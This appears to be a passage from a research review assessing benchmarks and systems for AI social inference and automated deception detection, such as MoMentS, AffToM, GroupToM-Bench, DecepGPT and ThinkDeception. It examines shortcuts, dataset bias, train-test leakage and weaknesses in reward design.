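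Evidence is mixed on whether lessons from games apply elsewhere. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) compared the courtroom clips with the game show *Box of Lies*. A network trained on the show did better on courtroom lies than on the show's own lies, but adding the show's clips to the courtroom training data didn't help. Training on InfoCon, however, improved Qwen3-Omni's results on courtroom videos. The relation between a question and its answer probably carries over better than facial expressions do, since people change the subject in much the same way in films, games and conversations at home.

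In recordings of people with something real to lose, however, researchers seldom know what the speaker was hiding. *Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covers 1,039 calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. After 212 of the calls, the company notified the US financial regulator that a report would be late. The paper treats these late filings as a sign that the managers had been evasive.

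A language model's checklist of evasive answers barely predicted the late filings, with an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen call followed by a late filing gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen call that wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Call length scored 0.71, and a model using only the sound averaged 0.85 over several runs. When Chen and Zhang swapped the recordings between calls, the sound model's score fell to chance, and they concluded that the predictive information was in how the managers spoke.

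That would be an important exception to the finding that voices add little to words, but the test doesn't establish it. A recording might also reveal a company's size or the quality of its phone line, and swapping the recordings would remove those clues too. Late filing is also an imperfect sign of evasion, because a company can file late even when its managers answered every question directly. To find out whether the sound reveals evasion, people would first have to label which answers are evasive.

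## Testing social inference that the transcript does not give away

After the fourth round of a game, Ana suggests playing another. "Sure," says Ben. "Why not?" says Carla. "Fine," says Dev, glancing at the clock. The transcript shows everyone agreeing, but anyone who saw the glance would suspect that Dev wanted to go home.

A researcher could turn this moment into a multiple-choice question that asks whether Dev is excited, is angry with Carla, doesn't understand the rules, or would rather leave but doesn't want to disappoint the others. A model could choose the last option without seeing the video, because it is the longest and most carefully worded, and people often feel that way late in the evening. A correct answer is evidence that the model noticed the glance only if it couldn't have inferred the answer from the conversation, the options or general knowledge about people.

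*FANToM* (2023), a test of theory of mind in written conversations, follows two design rules. A model shouldn't be able to find the answer by simpler processes, such as matching words. The person's mental state must also differ from the model's own. If Ana and the model both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa, the answer "on the sofa" doesn't show whose belief the model is reporting.

### What each control rules out

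Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing or replacing part of what the model receives.

| Control | What the model receives | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question and the options | The options or general knowledge give the answer away |
| Text only | The question, the options and the transcript | The words are enough |
| No subtitles | The pictures without the words | The pictures are enough, or they contain readable text |
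| Mismatched video | The transcript with video from another moment | The model isn't using what the video shows |

These scores are hard to interpret without human scores under the same conditions. If people do better with the video than with the transcript alone and a model doesn't, the video must contain useful information that the model is missing.

A mismatched video is a stricter control than no video. A model trained on video and text together might do worse without video just because the input is unusual. A mismatched video keeps the usual form of the input and changes only the content.

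### Answers that give themselves away

Social-IQ, a 2019 benchmark, asked multiple-choice questions about videos of social situations. *DeSIQ* (2023) showed that models could exploit a shortcut in its answer options and score well without necessarily understanding the situations. To fix this, DeSIQ replaces every wrong option with the right answer to another, randomly chosen question. All the options then come from people who were trying to write a correct answer, so their style no longer separates right from wrong. But a borrowed answer may be easy to rule out because it doesn't fit the new question, as when "She's proud of her son" is an option for a question about a man.

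The problem persisted in a later version, Social-IQ 2.0. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on the Social-IQ 2.0 questions and answer options, with no video, sound or transcript. The models got 51% to 56% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They scored even higher, 55% to 61%, on the first questions collected for the paper's own benchmark.

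They then built a check into the software that their question writers used. For each new set of options, a GPT model answered the question six times without any information about the film, and the order of the options changed each time. If the model was right at least five times, the software flagged the set as biased. A set that the model answered correctly four times would still pass, so the check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

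The finished benchmark has 2,335 questions about 168 short films. Each question comes with a short extract, averaging 42 seconds, and a longer one that starts at the beginning of the film. The table shows the accuracy of the same four models with the short extracts.

| | Question only | With transcript | With transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
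| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| LongVA-7B | 34.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The models' final scores averaged about 23 points above guessing. About half of that gain came from the question and options alone, and the transcript and the video each added roughly a quarter. Reporting only the last column would make the models look much better at understanding films than they are.

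The content of the video seems to have helped. Video added 7.9 points on questions where the writers had marked body language as important, compared with 3.6 on those that depended on how someone spoke. If the models had merely benefited from having a picture, the two gains should have been more similar. Villa-Cueva and colleagues didn't compare the right video with a mismatched one, which would have tested this more directly.

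Video of the short extracts raised the score of the best model, LLaVA-Video-72B, from 62.1% to 67.7%. With the longer extracts, video added only 2.8 points. The models received 64 frames either way. Those frames were less than a second apart in a typical short extract but about six seconds apart in a long one, so a glance like Dev's could fall between frames. Three people who watched the longer extracts with sound averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions, about 20 points above the best model. Nobody tested people on the transcripts alone, so we don't know how much of their advantage came from watching.

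Better prompts can still improve newer models' accuracy on these questions. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) prompts a model to consider what it can see, then the situation, then the social norms that apply. This raised accuracy on MoMentS by 5.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. In MIDA, a similar approach of describing the speaker's face or voice first made models worse at judging factual claims. Characters in short films may be easier to read because the actors want the audience to understand them.

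#### The same test, scored two ways

The scoring method can also affect how much the pictures seem to matter. In *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about the motives of characters in 1,000 picture stories. Several motives could be correct at once. The exact-match score counted an answer only if it included all the correct motives and no others, while the F1 score gave credit for partial overlap.

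When Chung and colleagues replaced the pictures with text that included captions, Gemini 3 Flash's exact-match score fell from 35.7% to 13.6%, but its F1 fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%. The pictures therefore seem much more important when judged by exact match than by F1. The model may still have found most of the right motives from the text but been less able to rule out extra ones. Grok-4.1-Fast lost about one point on each measure.

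Another approach is to divide the evidence between video and text so that neither is enough alone. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), MuMA-ToM puts separate information in its videos and its text. *SIV-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of social interactions, supplies subtitles and audio with its videos, so researchers can add or remove the words without changing the pictures.

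### A question the words can't answer

Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *FriendBench* around whether two people had met before, which the transcript was unlikely to reveal. They took 20-second clips from 96 conversations in which pairs discussed choices such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other. All the pairs played the same game, so the topic did not show which ones did.

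Separate groups of more than 90 people read, heard or watched the clips, and 26 models received the same material. The video included sound.

| | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither people nor models could reliably answer from the transcript. The best model scored 56.2%, about what you would expect from luck, especially for the highest of 26 scores. Any accuracy above chance in the other rows must therefore come from how the pairs spoke and behaved.

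People improved again when they could see the pair, but the best model score was the same with and without the picture. With only 96 pairs, the five-point gap between the majority vote and the best video model could be due to chance. A clearer difference is that the best video model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote recognised 74.5% and 70.2%.

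Girard and colleagues separated the ability to tell the groups apart from a preference for one answer. Their measure of ability, d′, is zero for a judge who answers "familiar" equally often for both groups, whatever that rate is. It was 1.16 for the majority vote and 1.12 for the model, so the two were about equally good at telling the groups apart. However, the model needed stronger evidence to answer "familiar". The models that answered NEUTRAL too often on MIDA might have a similar problem, but the published MIDA scores are too incomplete to calculate d′.

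This is the best-controlled of these tests, but it covers pairs rather than groups. The answer is also a fact that someone could look up, unlike Dev's wish to go home.

### When everyone seems to agree

If Ben and Carla were tired too, all four might play another round that nobody wanted, because each thought the others were keen. Psychologists call this the Abilene paradox, and a June 2026 benchmark of group reasoning includes it.

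*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 scenarios with more than 3,000 questions. Experts decided what each character privately wanted and what stopped people from speaking openly, such as a powerful boss. AI models then wrote the dialogue and produced one picture of each scene. Tang and colleagues say the tested models receive the characters' private states alongside their public conversation, so the main difficulty is working out how the group will behave.

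The questions have seven levels. Three cover individuals' beliefs, desires and intentions, and the other four cover tension in the group, the effect of its structure, what the group will do, and why. On the five multiple-choice levels, any combination of the four options could be correct, so guessing would score 6.7%. The other two levels required written answers, which GPT-5 graded from 0 to 100.

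Tang and colleagues tested eleven models and a separate group of people. They repeated the test without pictures on people and two of the models. The table shows the average scores within each set of levels.

| | Individuals | Individuals, text only | Groups | Groups, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.6 | – | 56.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | – | 53.4 | – |
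| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 74.1 | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6 | 70.1 | 43.3 | 42.8 |

People lost only about four points without the picture, so they could work out most of the answers from the text. Poor vision therefore can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 points below people on group questions. GPT-4o lost about half as much as people did without the picture, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost half a point. Tang and colleagues describe these small losses as a sign of "severe visual blindness", which may be fair for Qwen3-VL-8B but seems less so for GPT-4o.

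GPT-4o's score also fell by an oddly similar amount on each of the seven levels, between 1.8 and 2.1 points. With a few hundred questions per level, chance alone would normally produce more variation, so other researchers should repeat this test before anyone relies on it.

#### Too optimistic, or a test full of failures?

Tang and colleagues examined 100 wrong predictions about what a group would do. The most common mistake was expecting everyone to reach a sensible agreement, which accounted for 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. They conclude that models treat a group's decision as the sum of what its members want and miss the effects of pressure and hierarchy.

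But the experts designed the scenarios around moments where this simple reasoning fails. If most of the groups end up making a bad decision, a model that always predicted trouble would seem good at social inference. In ordinary life, people who say they agree often do. A fairer test would include an equal number of scenarios where the agreement is genuine and works out well, and would report how often models wrongly predicted trouble.

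Tang and colleagues raise another possibility, that safety training makes models reluctant to predict destructive behaviour. They suggest comparing models from before and after that training. They also note that the scenarios mostly reflect Western norms. In some other settings, going along with a senior colleague may be ordinary politeness rather than a sign of hidden tension.

*MeetingToM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) uses recordings of real meetings to test whether models can tell what individual participants are thinking, whom a speaker is addressing, and whether the group has reached a real consensus or a "pseudo-consensus", in which people hide their disagreement because of social pressure. Wang and colleagues found that current models had persistent trouble using nonverbal cues, inferring hidden attitudes and telling the two kinds of consensus apart.

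The recordings come from the AMI Meeting Corpus, an existing research collection. The dataset page for *MeetingToM* lists the new labels as "Coming Soon". Other researchers will need those labels to check how many cases of pseudo-consensus the dataset contains and whether a reader could have found them from the transcript.

### Feelings that depend on what others know

The most recent of these tests, *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), requires models to infer what one person thinks another person feels. In one example, a woman sees a fake medical report saying that her husband is infertile. Her husband realises that she believes it and concludes that she feels wronged. When he later sees her find the real report, he concludes that she feels disbelief and guilt. To answer correctly at each point, a model has to track both what she knows and what he knows about her.

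AffToM has 1,922 questions about 258 videos, mostly short dramas and clips from films and television. Of the 1,822 multiple-choice questions, about 1,070 concern one person's feelings, motives or likely behaviour, and about 755 involve nested beliefs like the husband's.

#### Filtering out the easy guesses

AI models wrote the questions and answers. To find questions that gave themselves away, Hu and colleagues asked a language model to choose an answer without the video and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the four options:

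S = −(1 / log 4) × Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to an option, and the sum covers all four options. If each option gets 25%, S is 1. If one gets 97% and the others get 1% each, S is about 0.12. A low S is meant to flag questions whose answer the transcript gives away, but S is just as low when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

The software combined S with a score for question quality and sent weak questions back for revision. Of 4,174 questions, 2,340 passed the automatic checks for shortcuts, and people then reviewed those. Hu and colleagues also removed some emotional wording, for example changing "react negatively" to "show a particular emotional reaction".

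#### What the subtitles added

Hu and colleagues tested 22 existing models and trained a small one, AffToM-R1, on 19,759 similar questions about other videos. In the main test, models received 64 frames from each video. In another test, four models also received subtitles.

| | One person | Nested beliefs | All multiple-choice | All, with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 52.1% | 63.6% | 68.2% |
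| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3% | 45.0% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| AffToM-R1 | 65.5% | 50.6% | 59.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the model it started from | 57.8% | 37.2% | 49.3% | 53.7% |
| People, on 250 questions | 92.1% | 84.5% | 88.8% | – |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 was the best existing model on both kinds of question. With subtitles, its score on nested beliefs rose to 57.0%, still below the human score of 84.5%. The human score comes from about 110 questions and has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the gap is too large to be sampling error. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the human participants heard the audio. If they did, the scores with subtitles are the fairer comparison.

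The models clearly used the videos, since every model in a separate comparison did much better with eight frames than with the question alone. But no test gave the models subtitles without frames, so we can't tell how much the frames would add for a model that already had the dialogue.

Removing the subtitles may not have removed all the words, either. In one published example, Qwen3.5-27B quoted a character saying "I'm here to buy things". If that example comes from the main test, the model must have read captions embedded in the picture, which short online dramas often have. To remove all the words, researchers would have to blur such captions too.

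#### Knowing too much

That example also shows why these questions are hard. A man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a frightened woman sprays him. The question is what he thought she thought of him before she used the spray. The correct answer is that he thought she saw him as an ordinary shopper. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he knew she felt threatened, and cited the later spraying as evidence.

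The model had processed the whole video, and its answer credited the man with knowledge he didn't have yet. Hu and colleagues found that this was the most common type of error two Qwen models made on questions about the time before an important event. In paired questions, models more often got only the later question right than only the earlier one. A model judging Carla's claim in Werewolf would make the same mistake if it called her a liar because of a swap she hadn't seen. Questions about the time before the event meet the rule that a person's beliefs should differ from the model's, because a model that just reports what happened gets them wrong.

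*CoMMET* (March 2026) also tests whether models can keep up as people's minds change. It adapts a storybook task from psychology into questions about seven kinds of mental state, as well as moral judgments. In one story, Leo sees a blue robot and changes his mind, so an answer about what he wants that was correct earlier may now be wrong. *CoMMET* covers a wider range of mental states than AffToM but puts less emphasis on groups.

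### Who decides how Dev feels?

In Werewolf, a researcher can check a player's card to confirm their role. But to label how the player feels about playing another round, the researcher needs a script, other people's judgments or the player's own answer.

The writer of a scripted scene can decide that Dev is tired. In GroupToM-Bench, the experts who designed the characters also wrote the correct answers, so what each character wants is settled, but the dialogue and picture might not convey it. People who hadn't helped create the scenarios scored about 90 overall, which suggests that most scenarios do convey it. The score doesn't show that real people hide their feelings in the ways the experts imagined.

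If Dev is a real person, or a character in someone else's film, researchers usually ask viewers to interpret his behavior. In MoMentS, agreement among three people had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73 (a version of kappa for more than two people). MultivationBench's three annotators reached 0.75 to 0.81 on motives. This is good agreement for such subjective questions, but viewers can agree and still be wrong. If Dev looked at the clock because he hoped there was time for two more rounds, everyone who called him tired would have made the same mistake.

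For AffToM, four students rated 100 questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether the given answer was reasonable. Their reported agreement of 0.81 to 0.85 is the reliability of the four ratings averaged together. The standard conversion gives about 0.52 to 0.59 for a single student. Like MIDA's checkers, the students could already see the answer they were judging. The better evidence for the labels is that five other people, answering the questions themselves, picked the official answer 88.8% of the time.

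#### Asking the people themselves

Viewers can't detect a disagreement that leaves no sign in the conversation. Suppose Ana and Carla agree to "vote for the Robber", but Ana means Dev and Carla means Ben. Neither is hiding anything, and both think they have agreed. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studies conversations that end in this kind of apparent agreement. It confirms the hidden disagreement from the participants' differing answers to the same question. The system under test has to find the possible misunderstanding and write a question that would reveal it.

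This gives a firmer label than a viewer's impression for a concrete question such as "Whom are you voting for?" It works less well for feelings. Dev might tell a researcher that he was happy to play on for the same reason he said so to his friends. If the researcher asks him after the game, he may remember how much fun the last round was rather than how he felt when he agreed to it. Different answers also show that two people disagree but not whether either knew it, so they can't by themselves distinguish a misunderstanding from a pseudo-consensus.

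Researchers could combine these methods in a new set of recordings. Before anyone spoke, each player could privately rate how much they wanted another round. Viewers could then try to guess the ratings from the transcript, the sound or the full video. The ratings wouldn't be perfect, but players would be reporting their own wishes at the time they had them.

### Have scores risen with newer models?

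Within a benchmark, newer models of similar size usually do better. On AffToM's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B 51.9% and Qwen3.5-9B 53.5%. On nested beliefs, scores rose less, from 36.0% to 39.9% and then 40.4%. On GroupToM-Bench, Alibaba's models improved from 17.2% to 34.3% over three generations at predicting what a group will do. OpenAI's progress on that benchmark was less obvious, as GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by about three points on group questions and scored slightly below it on questions about individuals.

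The models in these tests are generally newer than those in MIDA and MISID. AffToM includes GPT-5.5, but even that was no longer among the newest models when AffToM appeared in November 2026. The tests differ too much for the higher scores to show that newer models are better at detecting lies.

A few models have results on both kinds of test. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-lite scored 58.3% on AffToM, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but on InfoCon's two-way grouping it did no better than always answering "consistent" would have. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on GroupToM-Bench's questions about beliefs, some of which involve deliberate deception, but did worse than random guessing on the novices' factual claims in MIDA.

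The most likely reason is that the models received different evidence. AffToM's videos average about six minutes and usually follow a story, while InfoCon's much shorter clips leave out the earlier conversation. GroupToM-Bench includes the characters' private states, which MIDA has to hide. GPT-4o can apparently reason about a deceiver whose aims it knows, but this is little evidence that it could discover those aims by watching Ben.

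Training an existing model can improve scores faster than waiting for a new one. AffToM-R1 has only four billion parameters, but on roughly 755 questions about nested beliefs it got about 11 fewer right than GPT-5.5. Some of this may come from learning how the software that wrote the test questions phrases its answers, since it also wrote the training questions. But training also raised AffToM-R1's scores by 4.8 to 6.7 points on four sets of questions from other sources, so it probably learned something more general too. On one of these sets, Social-IQ 2.0, its score rose from 65.1% to 70.0%, though older models had already reached 56% without seeing any of the videos.

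## Lie detectors trained on single speakers, and their use outside research

The high scores often quoted for AI lie detection mostly come from a simpler task than following a Werewolf game. A program receives a short clip or transcript of one person and chooses between "truth" and "lie". *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on automatic deception detection and found reported performance from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. Guessing usually scores about 50% on this task, compared with 33% on MIDA's factual claims.

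### Clips from courtrooms, a game show and a laboratory

Many of the best scores come from Real-life Trial, a courtroom collection introduced by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues in 2015. It has 61 deceptive and 60 truthful clips, averaging 28 seconds. According to *SVC 2025* (2025), a paper on a deception detection competition, the clips include famous cases such as the Jodi Arias trial, testimony from people exonerated with help from the Innocence Project, and defendants' statements from television programmes about crime. Clips are labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. But a verdict decides guilt, not whether everything the person said was true, so the label is sound only if the clip contains a claim that the verdict contradicts.

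*Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that the first detector for these clips used hand-coded features and was right 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 62% for people.

DOLOS is much larger, with 1,675 clips of 213 people telling stories on a television game show. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts 899 deceptive clips and 776 truthful ones, so always answering "lie" would be correct 53.7% of the time. The show's makers presumably know which stories are invented, so these labels should be more reliable than the courtroom ones, but the storytellers have little to lose.

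The Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D) contains videos recorded in a laboratory. Each of 80 people made four statements about people they knew: a true and a false claim to like someone, and a true and a false claim to dislike someone. All 320 videos are therefore labeled as truthful or deceptive, and each speaker lies in exactly half of their videos.

### Scoring well without detecting lies

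Suppose a collection contains six clips of Ben, and he is lying in five. If researchers divide the clips at random, four might go into the training data and two into the test. A program could learn that Ben's face usually goes with "lie" and get the test clips right without learning anything about lying. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of Ben's clips on the same side of the split.

Real-life Trial is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its 21 women appear in 76 clips, an average of 3.6 each, and its 35 men in only 45. Separating the speakers doesn't remove every shortcut. Mambreyan found in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* that 64.5% of the women's clips were lies, compared with 26.7% of the men's. Labeling every woman's clip a lie and every man's clip truthful would therefore be correct for 82 of the 121 clips, or 67.8%, which is within the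 original detector's accuracy range.

Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, tested whether a classifier could use this shortcut. They trained one to recognise the speaker's sex from the video, then counted "female" as "lie" and "male" as "truth". Its accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained on the lie and truth labels using the same features, although the second classifier had a higher AUROC (69.3% against 59.3%). When they tested leading techniques on a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance.

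Sex doesn't fully explain these results, however. Mambreyan's classifiers, given hand-coded facial expressions, scored 72% to 78% when trained on the real labels and only 60% to 65% when trained on sex. The difference could come from real signs of lying, or from other shortcuts such as recognising individual speakers.

A program can also learn to predict the label from the setting if most exonerated people speak in an interview room and most guilty defendants in a courtroom. With transcripts, it can use the topic, since someone describing years of wrongful imprisonment is likely to have a "truthful" label.

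Every speaker in MU3D lies in two of four videos, so a program gains no advantage from recognising the speaker, their sex or the room. A method that does well on courtroom clips but badly on MU3D may have been relying on these shortcuts.

### Language models judging single speakers

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and older methods on both collections. The prompt described the task and included a transcript, a recording or both, and the model answered "Truthful" or "Deceptive". In some tests, the prompt also included two to ten labelled examples from other clips.

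| Method | Real-life Trial | MU3D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript with labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on transcripts | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, video only, no training | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, transcript and video, no training | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Small neural network, trained on video only | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Small neural network, trained on words, sound and video | 83.5% | 60.4% |
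| Always the commoner answer | 50.4% | 50.0% |

The network trained on video alone classified 82.1% of the courtroom clips correctly, but only 54.1% of the MU3D videos. Miah and colleagues suggest that courtroom lies are unrehearsed and come with revealing expressions, whereas MU3D's speakers could hide such signs. That may be part of the reason, but the network could also have learned which people, or which sort of people, tend to lie in the courtroom clips. The researchers used stratified folds, which each contain the same proportion of lies but don't by themselves keep all of one person's clips in the same fold.

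GPT-4o did better when the examples resembled the statement it was judging. On the courtroom clips, its accuracy rose from 71.7% with random examples to 79.6% with similar ones. Some of the similar examples might have come from the same trial as the statement. But only about five of the ten most similar transcripts had the same label as the statement, so GPT-4o couldn't have done this well just by copying the most common label.

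The study's third collection contained 1,600 hotel reviews. People were paid to write the deceptive ones, while the truthful ones came from sites such as TripAdvisor. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were also fake, so copying the labels of similar reviews would have worked better here. GPT-4o's 74.5% accuracy may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise the paid writers' style.

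Asking the models to explain their answers lowered their accuracy on the courtroom clips. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, explained that it judged 16 MU3D statements deceptive because they were vague, but 11 of them were true. This rule is plausible but can fail because people often speak vaguely about their feelings.

The multimodal models had trouble with the video itself. One wrote that a woman made "minimal hand gestures" when the dataset's annotations recorded complex hand movements. These models sampled only a few frames, while the small network received ten per second. The study's language models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may perceive more.

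### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Three systems from 2026 describe the speaker's behaviour in writing as well as giving a verdict. An investigator could check that description against the recording, which isn't possible with a verdict alone. But how each system learns to write its description limits what the description can prove.

Huang and colleagues trained DecepGPT to imitate reports that contain visual cues, audio cues, reasoning and a prediction. AI models drafted the reports, and people corrected them. The training also pushes predictions based on visuals alone and audio alone towards the combined prediction, so that the system doesn't ignore either source. It doesn't separately reward good reasoning.

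Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, built their training set from the 2,320 videos in DOLOS, MU3D and Bag-of-Lies, a laboratory collection in which people describe pictures. The system first learns to connect sights and sounds with text, then imitates written reasoning, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives points for them:

- Format: 1 point if all the required parts are present, and −1 if not.
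- Accuracy: 1.5 points for the right verdict, −1 for the wrong one and −1.5 for none.
- Evidence: up to 1 point for describing evidence in terms close to those of a reference description, and −1 if the similarity is below a threshold.

The evidence reward measures agreement with the reference, so if the reference mentions a trembling voice that isn't in the recording, the system is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

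Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkDeception*, used 10,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning about videos from DOLOS, Real-life Trial, Box of Lies and MDPE, a collection that also covers personality and emotion. After imitation training, reinforcement learning moves gradually from easy cases, where both face and voice show supposed signs of lying, to cases where neither does. The system receives rewards for the right format, the right verdict and good reasoning. The reasoning reward averages three scores. For two of them, a small judge model checks the descriptions of the face and voice against measurements from the video. The third concerns "cross-modal conflict", such as confident words in a nervous voice.

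This third score adds a point for discussing a conflict if the clip is a lie and subtracts one if the clip is truthful, whether or not the clip contains a conflict. The system could learn to describe a conflict whenever it has already classified the speaker as lying, so an investigator shouldn't treat that description as independent evidence.

#### Scores within and across collections

The table separates tests on a collection the system trained on from tests on one it supposedly didn't.

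| Test | DecepGPT | DeceptionX | ThinkDeception | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS, after training on it | 73.2% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 53.7% |
| Bag-of-Lies, after training on it | 63.5% | 61.4% | – | 50.2% |
| MU3D, after training on it | 61.3% | 60.6% | – | 50.0% |
| DOLOS, after training on others | 63.5% | 58.4% | – | 53.7% |
| Bag-of-Lies, after training on others | 59.6% | 56.3% | – | 50.2% |
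| MU3D, after training on others | 57.2% | 56.4% | – | 50.0% |
| Real-life Trial, after training on others | – | – | 71.2% | 50.4% |
| Box of Lies, after training on others | – | – | 69.4% | 82.2% |

DecepGPT loses about ten points on DOLOS when it hasn't trained on it, and DeceptionX loses about twelve. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, since the other two collections contain only 645 clips. On MU3D, both systems did slightly worse after training on the 2,000 clips from the other two collections than after training on MU3D itself. Over the three transfer tests, DecepGPT averaged 60.1% and DeceptionX 57.0%. Both systems beat chance, but only by a few points on the laboratory collections.

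In Miah and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 67.9% using only MU3D's transcripts, higher than either system scored using faces and voices. The studies may have divided the data differently, but the result fits the evidence from human studies that words carry most of the usable information.

ThinkDeception's transfer scores look much better, but they have two problems. Song and colleagues describe Real-life Trial and Box of Lies as unseen, yet both contributed to the 10,000 reasoning examples, and the imitation training used a subset of those examples. Unless that subset left out both collections, the system was trained on some of the test material. Also, most statements in Box of Lies are deceptive, so always answering "lie" would score 82.2%, compared with the system's 69.4%. The 69.4% would be more impressive if the test used a balanced selection of truthful and deceptive clips, but the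 paper doesn't mention one.

The reward for discussing conflict also seems to help mainly with familiar material. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on DOLOS and 7.5 on MDPE, but only 1.6 on Real-life Trial, and rose by 1.7 on Box of Lies.

Huang and colleagues also introduced T4-Deception, a dataset taken from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*. Three contestants claim the same identity, and two of them are lying, so always answering "lie" would be right 66.7% of the time. DecepGPT scored between 61.1% and 64.7% when trained and tested within each country, and averaged 57.7% when trained on one country and tested on another. All of these scores are below what always answering "lie" would achieve.

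A trained system's reported margin over ordinary models also depends on who tested the ordinary models. On DOLOS, GPT-4o scored 66.4% in Huang and colleagues' tests, which gave it only video, and 59.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which added sound. On Real-life Trial, Song and colleagues reported 38.1% for Qwen3-Omni, while Bian and colleagues reported 52.9%. The clips can differ too, as when Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, removed corrupted videos from Real-life Trial and kept 108.

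### From courtroom to Werewolf, and back

Kang and colleagues tested methods from the Real-life Trial (courtroom) and Box of Lies (game show) research on MIDA's novice recordings. Random guessing would classify about 42 of the 127 factual claims correctly. The courtroom method classified 15 correctly (11.8%) and detected none of the lies, and the game-show method classified 9 correctly (7.1%).

Both methods mostly answered NEUTRAL, an option that the original studies didn't have. Their seemingly complete failure to transfer therefore reflects how they handled a third label more than whether signs of lying in court also appear in Werewolf. Kang and colleagues give little detail about how they adapted or trained the methods, and the paper they cite for Box of Lies is about a different subject, sentiment and emotion analysis. A clearer test would use only the factual claims and require a choice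 between "truth" and "lie".

Transfer in the other direction was more successful. Bian and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on InfoCon's clips from films and Werewolf games, then tested it on the courtroom clips without training it on any of them. It got 75 of 121 right (62.0%), compared with 64 (52.9%) before the InfoCon training. Training on courtroom clips alone gave 77 correct answers, and training on InfoCon and then courtroom clips gave 83.

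The gain of 11 clips can't come from learning which courtroom speakers tend to lie, because the model hadn't seen their labels. But it may partly be luck, since the published totals don't show how many answers the training corrected and how many it spoiled. Chance would be a poor explanation if it corrected 11 and spoiled none, but a reasonable one if it corrected 40 and spoiled 29. The best result, 83 clips, is only one more than the 82 that the rule based on the speaker's sex would get.

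### The 94% claim

In *Lie detection and language models* (August 2026), the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear reported up to 94% accuracy on MU3D from transcripts alone. This is far above other results on the same collection, but it required information that a lie detector wouldn't usually have.

The method doesn't ask a model whether someone is lying. It runs each statement through Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, and records the numbers the model computes along the way. A simple statistical method, logistic regression, then learns which patterns of numbers go with true statements. The blogger tested it with increasing amounts of information:

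| What the method knows | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whether the speaker claims to like or dislike the person | 238 of 318 statements (74.8%) |
| Also, that exactly one of two similar statements by the same speaker is a lie | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
| Also, which of the speaker's other two statements was a lie | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |

Philosophy bear calls the last result provisional because of a possible leak between training and test data. The 74.8% figure is the fairest one to compare with other detectors, although it still relies on separate regressions for claims of liking and disliking.

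That separation matters because the method seems to detect feelings rather than lies. Someone who likes a colleague may reveal warmth both when praising her truthfully and when pretending to dislike her, so warmth would be a sign of truth in the first statement and of lying in the second. The blogger found that the pattern separating truths from lies among positive statements was unrelated or slightly opposite to the pattern among negative ones. The method would be of little use against Ben, whose claim to be the Troublemaker doesn't depend on whether he likes anyone.

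According to the post, investigators could often collect earlier statements from a suspect and find out which were true. This is plausible for some investigations, but investigators would rarely have two comparable statements and know that exactly one was false.

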